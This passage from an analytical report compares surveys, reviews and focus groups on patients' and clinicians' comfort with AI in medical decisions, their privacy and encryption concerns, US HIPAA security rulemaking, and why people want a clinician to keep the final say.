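The override may also explain part of the gap. Yesil doesn't mention an override when reporting the clinicians' answer. If Gallup left it out of the clinicians' question, the clinicians were judging how patients would feel about AI with less supervision.

A third possibility is that clinicians are right about the patients they see most. In a hypothetical clinic, 80% of patients come once a year and 60% of them are comfortable with AI, while the other 20% come six times a year and only 40% of them are comfortable. Overall, 56% of the patients are comfortable. But the frequent visitors account for 60% of appointments, so the patient is comfortable with AI at only 48% of appointments. The COMFORT survey of hospital patients gives some reason to expect this pattern, because people in poor health were much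 more negative about AI than healthy people.

Many clinicians use AI but doubt that patients would want it to make decisions. In Gallup's survey, 89% had used an AI tool or chatbot for work in the past year and 64% did not say that their patients were comfortable, so at least 53% were in both groups. Most of this use is far from letting AI make decisions. The most common uses were looking up medicines (78%) and symptoms or conditions (76%), though 53% had used AI to review test results, scans or images.

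Only 20% had received formal training in AI, whereas 73% of physicians told the AMA they had received some training. The word "formal" probably explains much of that difference.

### Gallup's 56% and Pew's 30%

Gallup's result also seems to conflict with Pew's June 2026 finding that 30% of adults would be comfortable with their own provider using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment.

| | Gallup, published November 2026 | Pew, June 2026 |
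|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Makes diagnosis or treatment decisions | Is used by the provider for things like diagnosis and treatment |
| Can the provider override it? | Yes, the question says so | Not mentioned |
| Whose answers count | Adults who saw a primary care provider in the past year | All adults |
| Comfortable | 56% | 30% |

Gallup found 26 points more comfort than Pew, even though it asked about AI that makes decisions and Pew asked about AI that a doctor uses, which sounds less alarming. The most obvious explanation is that Gallup told people the provider could overrule the AI. Pew didn't mention this, so some of its respondents may have imagined a doctor passing on whatever the software produced.

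Two other differences can be roughly sized:

- **Unsure answers.** In Pew's survey, 10% were not sure. If they had split in the same way as everyone else, the comfortable share would have been 33%.
- **Who was counted.** People who had not seen a primary care provider may be less comfortable with AI. Suppose they make up a quarter of adults and are half as likely to be comfortable, which is about as large as the gap between lower- and upper-income adults in Pew's survey. Gallup's figure for all adults would then be 49%.

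These allowances cut the gap from 26 points to 16. Sampling error could explain a few more points, but not most of the remaining gap. Timing is unlikely to explain much either, since Pew found the same level of discomfort in 2022 and 2026.

The remaining 16 points may not measure how much people value an override. Mentioning the override makes it easier to agree because it answers the main objection in advance. The wording also implies that the provider would notice a bad decision. The answer choices could matter too, as they seem to have in the ARISE survey. Gallup or Pew could settle the question by giving each wording to a random half of one sample.

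Other polls are consistent with the override explanation. ARISE found that about a quarter of adults were comfortable when the question did not mention supervision. Medical Economics' *Most Americans trust AI-generated health information, study says* reports that 36% were comfortable with AI in clinical decisions in a 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. (This is a share of the public, and it matches Gallup's 36% of clinicians only by coincidence.) In a San Francisco survey that described AI advice going to the patient's doctor, about 64% said they would trust it. But that survey had a 5% response rate and asked about trust rather than comfort, so the 64% is weaker support than it appears.

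### The CaPER survey

*Assessment of patient and physician sentiment on artificial intelligence use* (2025), by Saasouh, Ghanem and colleagues, came closer to a true paired survey. It compared 382 people who said they were physicians with 760 "patients", using the online Clinician and Patient Experience Registry (CaPER). The survey ran from 29 January to 26 March 2024 and reached people through websites, apps and pop-ups. Respondents were anonymous and unpaid. The "patients" were people who worked outside health care or did not work, so they were closer to a sample of the general public than to people under treatment.

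Physicians and patients both answered "How comfortable are you with reliance on AI systems for medical decision-making support?" on a seven-point scale. The question began "As a physician" or "As a patient". The most common answer was "extremely comfortable" among physicians and "quite comfortable" among patients. Physicians were more likely than patients to be neutral, and patients were more likely to answer "quite comfortable", but the groups did not differ significantly overall.

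None of the three uncomfortable answers drew much more than 10% of either group, so at most about 30% of patients were uncomfortable, compared with 60% in Pew's survey. The question may explain part of the gap, because it offered a neutral answer and asked about AI as "support". People willing to take an unpaid pop-up survey may also be unusually relaxed about technology. Men made up 62% of the patients, but at the rates of comfort Pew found for each sex, that would raise the share who were comfortable by only a percentage point or two.

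The second question was about how far people trusted AI compared with physicians in decisions such as the choice of treatment. About 30% of each group put most trust in the two working together, and a similar share of patients favoured AI within limits. The shares who trusted AI more, or physicians more, differed significantly between the groups, but overall trust did not. The test of overall trust is hard to interpret because it ranks the answers from low to high, and "no preference" has no obvious place in that order.

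The two groups also gave similar answers on how AI would affect the relationship between physician and patient. Their answers spread across the scale but leaned slightly towards AI strengthening the relationship. Pew's respondents were much more pessimistic, and nearly half expected the relationship to get worse.

Saasouh and colleagues conclude that physicians and patients have similar attitudes, but a non-significant difference does not prove that they agree. With groups of this size, the margin of error for the difference between two percentages near 50% is about 6 points, even if both groups are random samples, so the survey could easily miss a real gap of 4 or 5 points.

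A bigger problem is that many of the 382 respondents counted as physicians may not have been physicians. Fewer than one American adult in 200 is a physician, so 1,500 random internet users, the number who responded to the wider survey, should include about half a dozen. Either the recruiters sought physicians out, although the paper describes a survey of random users, or many of the 382 were not physicians. Nobody checked their qualifications. They include 3 people under 25 and 17 orthodontists, who in the United States are dentists rather than physicians.

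Respondents who falsely claimed to be physicians would make the two groups look more alike. If half of the 382 physician respondents were actually members of the public, a true gap of 12 points between physicians and patients would appear as a gap of 6, which could be too small for the survey to detect. The finding most vulnerable to this flaw is therefore that the groups agree.

The results by specialty are weaker still. Comfort with AI differed significantly between specialties, with most allergists reported as comfortable and most critical care physicians as slightly uncomfortable, but the sample had only 7 allergists and 4 critical care physicians.

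An earlier survey found more disagreement. One of its researchers told Healio (2023) that health professionals were more likely than other respondents to believe AI would do more harm than good, and that over 80% of the professionals did not use it in their practice. Health professionals' experience of AI has changed so much since then that the gap may have closed or reversed.

### Surveys backed by companies

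Two companies that sell software to clinicians have also published surveys of clinicians and patients. These are useful mainly for tasks that independent pollsters have not asked both groups about.

athenahealth sells health record software to medical practices. United States of Care (2025), a non-profit organisation that studies what people need from health care, combined the company's annual survey of physicians with its own poll of the public. The Harris Poll questioned 1,001 physicians in January 2025 without telling them who was paying, and only 6% of them used athenahealth as their main record system. Morning Consult had polled 2,517 adults online between 30 May and 2 June 2024. The surveys were therefore seven months apart and asked different questions, so they are not a paired survey. athenahealth's *When physicians and patients view AI in different ways* nevertheless treats the results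 as a difference in outlook.

Comparisons within each group are safer than comparisons between them, because a quirk that affects all of one group's answers equally drops out. The surveys overlap on two tasks:

| Task | Physicians comfortable | Adults comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes or other documentation | 64% | 49% |
| Planning treatment | 47% | 41% |
| Difference | 17 points | 8 points |

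Physicians drew a sharper line between paperwork and treatment than the public did. That makes sense, since doctors gain the most from faster paperwork and are responsible for the treatment. The public's figures of 41% for treatment, 37% for diagnosis and 33% for surgery only make sense as the shares who were comfortable with AI in these tasks. The report lists them as examples of tasks that make patients uncomfortable, but that would make surgery by AI the least worrying of the three.

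The public poll also asked who should be responsible if AI causes harm, a question that most surveys have put only to doctors or have limited to doctors' responsibility. Respondents named hospital systems (46%), health care providers (41%) and AI developers (39%). The shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could apparently choose more than one answer. These results suggest that people don't simply want the doctor to take the blame, even though 71% of London outpatients thought doctors should be responsible.

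Of the physicians, 61% were concerned that AI would cause a loss of human interaction. athenahealth has no obvious reason to exaggerate that worry. This finding seems to conflict with the CaPER physicians' mild optimism about the relationship with patients, but asking people about concerns invites them to report some, whereas CaPER offered "strengthen" and "weaken" as equal options.

Wolters Kluwer asked clinicians and patients about the loss of clinical skills. In its article *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 74% of clinicians expect this to be one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI, and 68% of patients share the concern. The AMA has asked physicians about skills in more detail, but the figure for patients is new. The 6-point gap is weak evidence that clinicians worry more, because chance alone could produce it unless each group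 had at least about 440 people. Wolters Kluwer sells vetted medical information and clinical decision-support software, so it benefits if clinicians and patients think that AI needs more oversight.

Wolters Kluwer has also asked patients about tasks missing from the independent polls. According to its *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension*, 63% approve of clinicians using AI to answer their emails, and 73% approve of its use for transcribing visits and writing notes. About 70% are comfortable with AI helping to obtain prior authorisation, the insurer's approval for a treatment before it goes ahead. This can be consistent with Pew's survey, in which 46% wanted no AI in decisions on insurance claims, because software that helps a doctor request approval serves the patient's interests, or at least seems to, while software that rules on a claim may not.

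Patients aged 55 and over were generally less comfortable with these uses than younger patients, the reverse of Pew's 2026 result for diagnosis and treatment. Older people may object more to AI in their dealings with the clinic than to AI in medical decisions, but the two samples are too different to confirm this.

### What a few dozen answers can show

Developers of record software can run their own paired survey cheaply. A team might ask 30 doctors and 30 patients whether AI should organise the data in the record, whether it should suggest diagnoses, and whether a person should directly control every decision. The table shows the margins of error for different sample sizes, assuming random recruitment and answers near 50%.

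| People in each group | Margin for one group | Margin for the difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | ±31 points |
| 30 | ±18 points | ±25 points |
| 50 | ±14 points | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±7 points |

A sample of 30 can be enough to show a large majority. If 27 of 30 doctors want a person to control every decision, the true share among doctors like them is plausibly between 74% and 97%. But if 24 of 30 patients say the same, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the survey can't show whether doctors care more than patients or both care equally.

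Small surveys do better when each person compares two things, because differences between respondents can't create the preference. Suppose 24 of 30 people are more willing to let AI organise their data than let it suggest a diagnosis, and the other 6 lean the opposite way. If people were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least that lopsided in favour of organising data would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 surveys.

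Surveying 3,000 people instead of 30 would not correct for bias in how the developers found their respondents or chose their questions. It would only make the biased result look more precise. Colleagues, friends and early users of a product are likely to think well of it, and they may know which answer the team is hoping for. The questions can also favour the product. A team whose software makes a doctor approve every suggestion has little reason to ask how much time people would give up for that approval, and nearly everyone will support human control when the question mentions no drawback.

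## Survey answers on privacy, security and encryption

Nearly everyone favours privacy when survey questions include no drawback. For example, 86% of physicians told the AMA that privacy assurances matter. Patients' answers vary far more, with the share who worry about their data when AI is involved ranging from about one in eight to seven in ten across surveys.

### Growing pessimism about security

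In December 2022, 37% of American adults told Pew that AI would worsen the security of patients' records, and 22% that it would improve it, IT-Online reports. By June 2026, about half expected AI to worsen the security of patients' health information, according to Yam and colleagues. This rise of roughly 13 points is far beyond sampling error, and Pew's other repeated questions showed no comparable rise in pessimism.

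The "not sure" option in 2026 probably lowered the figure, so the real rise may be larger. The question's wording is a bigger uncertainty, because Pew's reports describe the topic as patients' "records" in 2022 and as "health information" in 2026. If the question changed in the same way, some respondents in 2026 may have been thinking of what they type into a chatbot.

Respondents may also have been reacting to events that had nothing to do with AI. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a US company that processes insurance claims and payments for hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. They copied patients' data, locked the company's systems and demanded a ransom. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) calls it the largest breach of protected health data in US history. It affected about 190 million people, more than half the population. The chief executive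 of UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details on a remote-access page that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. People notified of the breach had reason to distrust any new software, with or without AI.

Americans are more pessimistic about the security of their personal information in general than about that of their health information. In February 2026, 71% said that the increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure and 3% that it would make it more secure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026). The 71% is 20 points above the figure for health information, which could mean that people trust hospitals with data more than they trust other organisations. A Swedish survey on electronic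 records, *Trust and digital privacy in healthcare*, is consistent with this. It found that 81.9% trusted the health service to protect their data from unauthorised access, compared with 70.6% who trusted the Swedish authorities in general. People in poor health were less trusting (66.7%) than people in good health (84.2%).

Some people who worry about privacy would still accept an AI tool. In Ohio State's 2024 poll, 70% had concerns about data privacy and 70% would be comfortable with AI taking notes during an appointment, so at least 40% felt both. Thompson quotes Ohio State's chief health information officer as saying that the hospital holds AI to the same standards as its electronic record. That would reassure only people who trust the record.

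### How the form of the question changes the figure

The lowest figure comes from Britain, where Browning, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 130 members of prostate cancer support groups in February and March 2024 about AI that helps a pathologist read biopsies (*Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*). The table shows their answer on privacy alongside others.

| Survey | What people answered | Share worried |
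|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 (Pew Research Center) | Will AI make personal information more or less secure? | 71% |
| Ohio State, 2024 (Thompson) | Whether they have concerns about data privacy | 70% |
| Pew, June 2026 (Yam and colleagues) | Will AI make the security of health information better or worse? | About 50% |
| Prostate surveillance, late 2025 (Chai and colleagues) | Tick any concerns that apply, from a short list | 20.9% |
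| Prostate biopsy, 2024 (Browning and colleagues) | Agree or disagree: "concerned about the privacy of my data" | 12.4% |

A direct question about privacy prompts people to think about it without asking them to weigh it against other concerns. Someone who is slightly uneasy counts the same as someone who would change hospitals over it. The 70% in Ohio State's poll is therefore the share with any privacy concern, and it does not measure how many would act on it.

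The men on active surveillance could tick as many concerns as they liked, and 57.3% ticked errors by AI, 48.2% a lack of human oversight, 20.9% privacy or misuse of data, and 12.7% energy or environmental costs. Each man ticked about 1.4 of these on average. Many who would have said yes to a direct question about privacy probably ticked only their one or two main worries, so the 20.9% is best read as the share for whom privacy is a leading worry.

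Other lists also rank accuracy above privacy, but with a smaller gap. *Patients Trust Their Doctor’s AI Agents 3x More Than Public AI* (2026), from Salesforce, which sells AI agents to health care companies, puts accuracy first among patients' concerns and data privacy second, each at about one in three. BenefitsPRO's *Most patients cautiously willing to trust medical AI but expect human oversight* (2026) gives 36% for accuracy and 30% for privacy and security. The figures are so close that both probably describe the same survey. The European Patients' Forum, an umbrella body for patient organisations, collected 874 responses for its *AI Survey Report 2026* (2026). Privacy is not among the concerns the report highlights, which are loss of empathy, biased decisions, wrong diagnoses and too little openness about AI.

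Agree-disagree statements have a different problem, which is that people tend to agree with whatever they read. This should have raised the figure in the British survey, but the scale also had a neutral point. Of the 129 men who answered, 16 agreed, 76 disagreed, 34 were neutral and 3 did not know. Even if all the neutral men had been worried, the share would have been only 39%. The form of the question can therefore explain some of the gap between 12% and 70%, but not all of it.

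The rest probably comes from what the respondents had in mind. The British men were thinking about an image of a tissue sample, examined in a hospital under a pathologist's supervision. Most Americans in the Ohio State poll were not being treated for anything and could imagine any data being sent anywhere. The men also had a lot of confidence in the people involved. Of the 130, 94% were comfortable with AI help as long as a pathologist remained responsible for the report, and 80.5% thought the pathologist should decide whether to use it. Only 20.8% preferred that AI not be used without their explicit consent. Thirty-six men wrote comments about AI, and none specifically raised data protection.

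The sample was limited. Only 12 of the 32 support groups contacted agreed to pass on the survey, at most about 12% of members replied, and 86% of those who did were over 65. The pathologists who drafted the questions had also been evaluating an AI tool for prostate biopsies. Browning and colleagues asked the hospital's clinicians similar questions, but only nine replied, of whom two worried about patients' privacy and five did not.

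Results can also reverse when a survey statement is worded in favour of AI instead of against it. *The application of artificial intelligence in diabetic retinopathy screening* (Barakat, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 309 Saudi doctors, most of them eye specialists. About 75% agreed that AI "can maintain the confidentiality of the patients' data" under existing privacy rules. People tend to agree with survey statements, which here favours AI. The word "can" also limits the statement to whether confidentiality is possible, so a doctor could agree while doubting that hospitals will manage it. The paper itself describes concerns about confidentiality as evident. The fieldwork ran from September 2020 to March 2022, before most doctors had used a chatbot.

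### Worries that nobody asked about

Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, studied Reddit discussions rather than survey answers. They collected about 5.8 million posts and comments from 14 medical communities, written between January 2020 and March 2026. A classifier trained on 1,400 hand-labelled posts picked out 6,514 about the security, privacy or trustworthiness of medical AI. The language model GPT-4o then sorted these by topic, matching the researchers' own labels about 95% of the time.

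Human oversight came up in 31.6% of the posts and safety in about 29%. Personally identifiable information was mentioned in 1.7% and sharing with third parties in about 0.5%. Nayan and colleagues conclude that people worry mostly about oversight, safety and accountability rather than traditional privacy risks.

Privacy looks rare in the narrow categories partly because the researchers divided it into more of them. They also sorted posts into six broad themes. The four about data (its collection, use, retention and security) together took 42% of posts, while trust and responsible AI, which includes oversight and safety, took 46%. Model training is the largest data topic, at 13.1%, but it includes discussion of how developers build and test medical AI, so it is not a count of people who object to software learning from their records. Many of the communities are for health workers and students,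 so the posts are a poor guide to what patients think.

A low level of worry can also mean that people have given up. *Artificial intelligence machine learning-driven outpatient appointment management* reports interviews about software that manages hospital appointments, in which most patients were unconcerned about data security. Some trusted the hospital, but one doubted that anyone's data is safe and accepted this as part of modern life. Nayan and colleagues found the same resignation on Reddit, and Chai and colleagues suggest it as one reason so few of the men under surveillance ticked privacy. An agree-disagree scale doesn't distinguish trusting patients from resigned ones, though a breach would probably surprise only the trusting ones.

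### Which fears are strongest

"Privacy concerns" covers at least five fears: that thieves might steal the data, that the organisation holding it might sell it, that technology companies might gain access to it, that AI models might be trained on it, and that an insurer, employer or government might use it against the patient. Few surveys separate these fears.

AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, came closest. In February 2026 it surveyed 1,031 adults aged 50 and over from a probability panel about giving health information to generative AI tools such as chatbots. Of these, 69% were not comfortable doing so. People who had reservations gave these reasons:

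| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Would rather have a doctor explain their health | 63% |
| Someone might share or sell the information without consent | 61% |
| Unsure how the AI system would use it | 58% |
| Privacy and security of their health data | 58% |
| Too little regulation of AI companies | 57% |
| Unclear who answers for harmful guidance | 57% |

Sale or sharing without consent is the most common fear about data, but it leads by only 3 points, about the margin of error even if all 1,031 people answered. The shares are so similar that many respondents probably chose most of the listed reasons. AARP also combined privacy with security, so its figures can't show how many people fear data theft in particular. The most common reason overall has nothing to do with data, so even perfect chatbot security would not remove it.

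These fears are older than generative AI. *A systematic literature review of health consumer attitudes towards secondary use*, published in 2020, covers the reuse of health data for purposes such as research. People in the reviewed studies worried about their data being lost, stolen, hacked or shared without consent, and breaches significantly lowered their trust in the organisation responsible.

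Answers differ much more depending on who would receive the data. *Patient Perceptions and Acceptance of Blockchain-Based Health Data Sharing in Oncology* (Moraes and Matos, 2026) surveyed 110 cancer patients at a hospital in Salvador, Brazil, between September and November 2023. Of these patients, 79.1% were comfortable sharing information with health professionals, but only 51.8% trusted hospitals with it, 15.5% the pharmaceutical industry and 10% the government. Hospital staff recruited the patients, which may have made answers about the hospital more favorable, but politeness does not explain a gap of more than 60 points between health professionals and drug companies.

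American adults make a similar distinction. Only 40% would share their health data to help companies develop AI, but they were much more willing to share it for their own care, according to a survey by Qlik, a data software company, reported in Medical Economics' *Patients trust doctors, not AI, with their medical data* (2025). The 40% figure comes closest to measuring two of the fears, use by technology companies and use to train models, but it combines them. A patient might let her own hospital train a model on her scans but refuse the same request from a technology company. Removing names does not satisfy everyone, since about half of the respondents in a survey described earlier objected to the use of de-identified data without consent.

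Patients' willingness to share data also depends on what they get in return. BenefitsPRO reports that nearly two-thirds of patients worldwide would share their full medical history with AI for a faster diagnosis. In Wolters Kluwer's *Do patients trust AI in healthcare enough to use it?*, only 32% of urban patients, 31% of suburban ones and 19% of rural ones would share their data for personalised health advice, even with a promise to anonymise it and not sell it to third parties. The second request was smaller, but so was the benefit. It also mentioned selling data, which may have worried people who had not considered that possibility. Both companies sell AI products to health care, so neither has an obvious reason to understate patients' willingness.

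None of these surveys asked directly whether patients fear that someone will use their data against them. The Brazilian patients' distrust of the government and Americans' resistance to AI in insurance decisions are consistent with that fear, but also with a general dislike of governments and insurers. The evidence so far suggests that people object most strongly to their data reaching organisations that are not treating them. Theft may trouble them just as much, but nobody has asked them to compare the two in a single question.

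### Surveys that mention encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only holders of a key can read it. Surveys on medical AI rarely mention it, but two surveys on electronic records do. Among the Brazilian cancer patients, 83.6% said they would be more willing to share their data if someone guaranteed anonymity and encryption. Moraes and Matos take this as support for a record system in which the patient holds the keys and can see each time someone accesses the record.

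The question combined anonymity and encryption, so the answers can't show which one persuaded people. Anonymity is easier to understand and may explain most of the effect. Patients also said only that they would be more willing, which is easy to say when the alternative is the same request without any guarantee. A hospital could learn more by randomly giving patients consent forms with or without a sentence on encryption and counting how many sign each version.

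*Towards EHR interoperability in Tanzania hospitals* (2014) lists encryption, antivirus software, firewalls and restricted access as ways to make electronic records safer. About 80% of respondents seem to have agreed that encryption would help. This is unsurprising, because someone who has never heard of a security measure can still guess that it improves security.

AARP's survey suggests that people may not know what such terms mean. When an AI tool claims to be "HIPAA compliant", 34% of adults over 50 believe that regulations will keep what they enter confidential, which AARP says is wrong. Most consumer AI tools fall outside the American health privacy law. The word "encrypted" on a consent form could easily reassure people in the same way about risks that encryption does not address.

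### How encryption works and where it stops

Encryption combines readable data with a secret number, the key, to produce characters that look random. Anyone with the right key can reverse the process. A common standard, AES, allows keys of 256 binary digits, which gives about 10^77 possible keys. No computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them, so criminals usually try another method, such as stealing a password.

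Encryption in storage scrambles data on disks, laptops and backups, and encryption in transit scrambles it while it travels between computers. A hospital needs both, because encrypting a database doesn't protect a message sent in plain text. Email is often left unencrypted. HIPAA Path's *HIPAA Email Encryption* cites a survey by Paubox, a company that sells encrypted email, in which only 54% of organisations always encrypted outgoing email containing patients' data. In a later Paubox survey, 73% of organisations that left it to the sender to encrypt had suffered an email breach in the past two years, compared with 52% of those that encrypted by default. Organisations that encrypt by default may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

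Data handled by an AI scribe has to be decrypted whenever it is used. The phone encrypts the recording and sends it to the vendor's server, which decrypts it because speech-recognition software needs the actual sound. A language model then reads the transcript as ordinary text, because it works by finding patterns among words and good encryption hides those patterns. The server encrypts the finished note and returns it to the hospital's system, which stores it encrypted and decrypts it whenever a clinician opens the chart.

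Homomorphic encryption could narrow this gap by letting a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, but it is far too slow for routine use with large language models. Some cloud servers instead decrypt data only inside a protected part of the processor, which the server's owner cannot easily inspect. This still requires trusting whoever made the chip and wrote the software that runs there.

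Encryption also does nothing about people who are allowed to read the data, or whom the system takes for people who are.

| What happens | Does encryption prevent it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a laptop or backup disk | Yes, if the key is elsewhere | Keeping less data on portable devices |
| Someone intercepts a recording on its way to the vendor | Yes | Processing it inside the hospital |
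| An attacker logs in with a stolen password | No | A second proof of identity |
| A clerk looks up a neighbour's record | No | Limits on access, access logs |
| A vendor reuses notes to improve its software | No, if it can decrypt them | Contracts, removal of identities, consent |
| An insurer uses a diagnosis against the patient | No, if it receives the data lawfully | Laws on how it may use the data |

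The Change Healthcare attack belongs in the third row, because once the attackers were inside the company's systems, the exposure depended on which files a logged-in user could open. The fears that stand out when people consider who would receive their data belong mostly in the last two rows, where a promise of encryption does not address the patient's concern.

### Measures for the remaining risks

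A hospital can run the AI on its own computers, so that no recording or chart goes to an outside company. The vendor then can't reuse the data, and thieves have one fewer place to steal it from. But the hospital has to buy the hardware, keep the model up to date and secure the system itself, which a small clinic may do less well than a large cloud company. Staff with access can still misuse what they see.

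Removing identities protects patients when their data is used outside their care, for example to train a model, but deleting names is not enough. Suppose a town has 20,000 residents whose birthdays are spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 58,000 combinations of birth date and sex, so around 70% of residents share theirs with no one else. Anyone with a list of residents and their birth dates could match most of the records to names. If the hospital keeps only the year of birth, the number of combinations falls to 160, and about 125 people share each one. For this reason, the standard method under HIPAA removes nearly every date except the year, along with most details of where a patient lives.

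Free text is harder to de-identify, because a visit note that mentions a rare disease or a crash reported in the local news can identify one person among the 125. Removing identities is also of limited use for chart summaries and draft replies, since the result has to go back to the right patient. A hospital can replace the name with a code before sending the text to a vendor and restore the name afterwards, but the vendor still receives the medical details.

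Access logs record who opened which chart and when. They don't block access, but they let a hospital identify a snooping employee afterwards, and they may deter staff who know about them. Someone has to check the logs. In the system that Moraes and Matos describe, patients can do this themselves because they can see every access, and they have the strongest interest in checking. In the British biopsy survey, all 130 men wanted the hospital to keep a record of what the AI had produced, and 84.6% wanted it to include every detail. Such a record would help to trace errors, but the hospital would have to protect it too.

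Deleting data early limits what a thief can take, and vendors keep recordings for very different lengths of time. Patients do not seem to value early deletion much. Only 7.3% of the men under surveillance said that deletion of their data would increase their trust in AI, the lowest share for any item on the list. That may be because they wanted their doctors to keep their records, or because they could not check that a company had deleted anything.

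### The American encryption rule

American law does not strictly require encryption of health data. HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers electronic health data, classes encryption in transit as "addressable", meaning that an organisation must consider it. An organisation that decides against encryption must write down why and, where reasonable, use an equivalent safeguard, according to HIPAA Path.

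The US Department of Health and Human Services published a proposal on 6 January 2025 for the first major update to the HIPAA security rule in more than ten years. It would add and expand requirements for encryption and for multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that was missing at Change Healthcare. The department received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. A coalition of more than 100 health care organisations, led by CHIME, an association of hospital technology executives, opposes the proposal, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

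The proposal was still pending in late 2026. The government's September 2025 regulatory agenda projected final action in May 2026, a date the department missed. The 2026 agenda projects final action in July 2027 and classes the rule as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*.

The EHR Association, which represents companies that make record software, objects that the proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. In *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), it argues that this leaves hospitals and vendors to guess what compliance means, and asks the department to name existing federal guidance. Avoiding named standards keeps a rule from going out of date, but the association points out that the department already names specific standards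 in its guidance on breaches. The association wants the department to issue a new proposal, which would probably delay the rule further.

Separately, the Senate passed the Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act by unanimous consent on 30 September 2026. The bill would lead to regulations requiring encryption, multi-factor authentication, system monitoring and tests in which experts try to break in. As of early December, the House had not passed it. The encryption requirement would take effect 36 months after enactment, so hospitals would have until at least the end of 2029.

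The department finalised a separate HIPAA rule on 19 November 2026, which amends the Privacy Rule and is easy to confuse with the stalled one. *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026) explains that the rule strengthens patients' right to see their health information and makes it easier for organisations to share information when they coordinate care. Patients gain some control over their data, but more organisations may hold copies of it. Each new copy needs its own encryption, and the staff of each organisation can read its copy.

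## Interviews and focus groups on why people want a human in charge

Most people want a clinician to have the final say, but surveys rarely ask them why. Their reasons affect whether they will still want this as AI improves. A patient who objects that nobody can check the AI's reasoning might accept an AI that gave better explanations, but that might not satisfy a patient who wants someone to answer for mistakes. Interviewers can ask people to explain their answers, and members of a focus group often respond to each other's reasons.

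Interviews can't show how common a reason is, because researchers speak to a few dozen volunteers and choose the topics. Counts of remarks can also mislead, because one talkative doctor can make a dozen. For *General Practitioners’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems*, Buck, Doctor and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 German general practitioners (GPs) in the spring of 2020 and sorted 307 remarks by topic. They filed 43 under human abilities that AI lacks and 4 under legal liability, but these figures don't show how many GPs gave each reason.

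Two reviews combine many small studies. *Exploring Primary Care Patients' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Mundzic, Bogdanffy and colleagues, 2025) covers six studies from the United States, Canada and Denmark, with interviews from October 2019 to January 2022. None dealt with language models such as ChatGPT. The review's reported total of 170 patients includes 10 health care providers from one study.

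*Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines 25 studies covering 528 patients. It reports high confidence in five of its six themes, including privacy and accountability. That rating reflects how well the studies support a theme, not how many patients share the worry. Both this review and the smaller one include *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which reports on 15 focus groups. Their 87 members make up half of the patients in the smaller review.

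### Following the AI's reasoning

German patients in six focus groups called human supervision a precondition for using AI, Gundlack, Thiel and colleagues report in *Patients’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Acceptance, Challenges, and Use in Medical Care* (2025). The groups, held between June 2022 and March 2023, included 35 patients. They wanted supervision because they could not understand how AI reaches a decision and thought a physician could better judge whether the result suits a particular person.

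American patients and relatives asked for something slightly different. Foresman, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, brought 17 of them together for one two-hour session on AI in diagnosis. They wanted to know the software's error rate, where its training data came from and whether it followed current medical guidelines. A hospital could answer all of these questions without explaining a single result. (The 528 patients in the larger review include both these groups, so the review does not confirm them independently.)

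Proof that a tool works might therefore matter more than an explanation. For *AI in Neurological Health Care*, Bedenik, Fennelly and Bennett (2026) held two focus groups in 2025 with 15 Irish people who had a neurological condition or a relative with one. The groups wanted clinicians to review scans read by AI until the technology had passed quality checks, which implies that the reviews could then stop.

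Some patients who had encountered medical AI in practice had the same attitude. Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, interviewed 9 patients, 16 clinicians and 5 developers in 2023. Two English hospitals had tried software that interprets stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans showing how the heart copes with exertion. One patient was "not really worried about how that outcome was achieved". Others pointed out that nobody explains how other diagnostic tools work either. A developer said explaining every decision would take too much time.

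An explanation is useful only to someone who can judge it, usually the clinician, so better explanations would help clinicians supervise AI but would not make supervision unnecessary. Greater accuracy might make it unnecessary, but some patients would still object, so something other than accuracy must matter to them. In one study that Mundzic and colleagues reviewed, some Latino patients with diabetes thought machines were more accurate than physicians but still wanted a person involved in their treatment. Norwegian prostate cancer patients in the larger review were more forgiving of human errors than of AI errors.

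### Knowing the patient

The heart software used only images and measurements. The clinicians also knew the patient's history and watched the patient during the test. They worried that without that information the software would underestimate the risk in some cases. One patient expected the consultant to compare the AI's result with the notes and spot anything odd.

This objection concerns what the AI knows, so it weakens as AI gets more information. Some AI scribes already read the patient's chart, but charts contain mistakes. One patient in Richardson and colleagues' focus groups described their own as "very inaccurate". Another participant wanted to be able to correct the AI the way a patient can correct a doctor during a conversation. The GPs interviewed by Buck and colleagues added that they learn things from gestures and facial expressions that are hard to put into words and so never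 reach the record.

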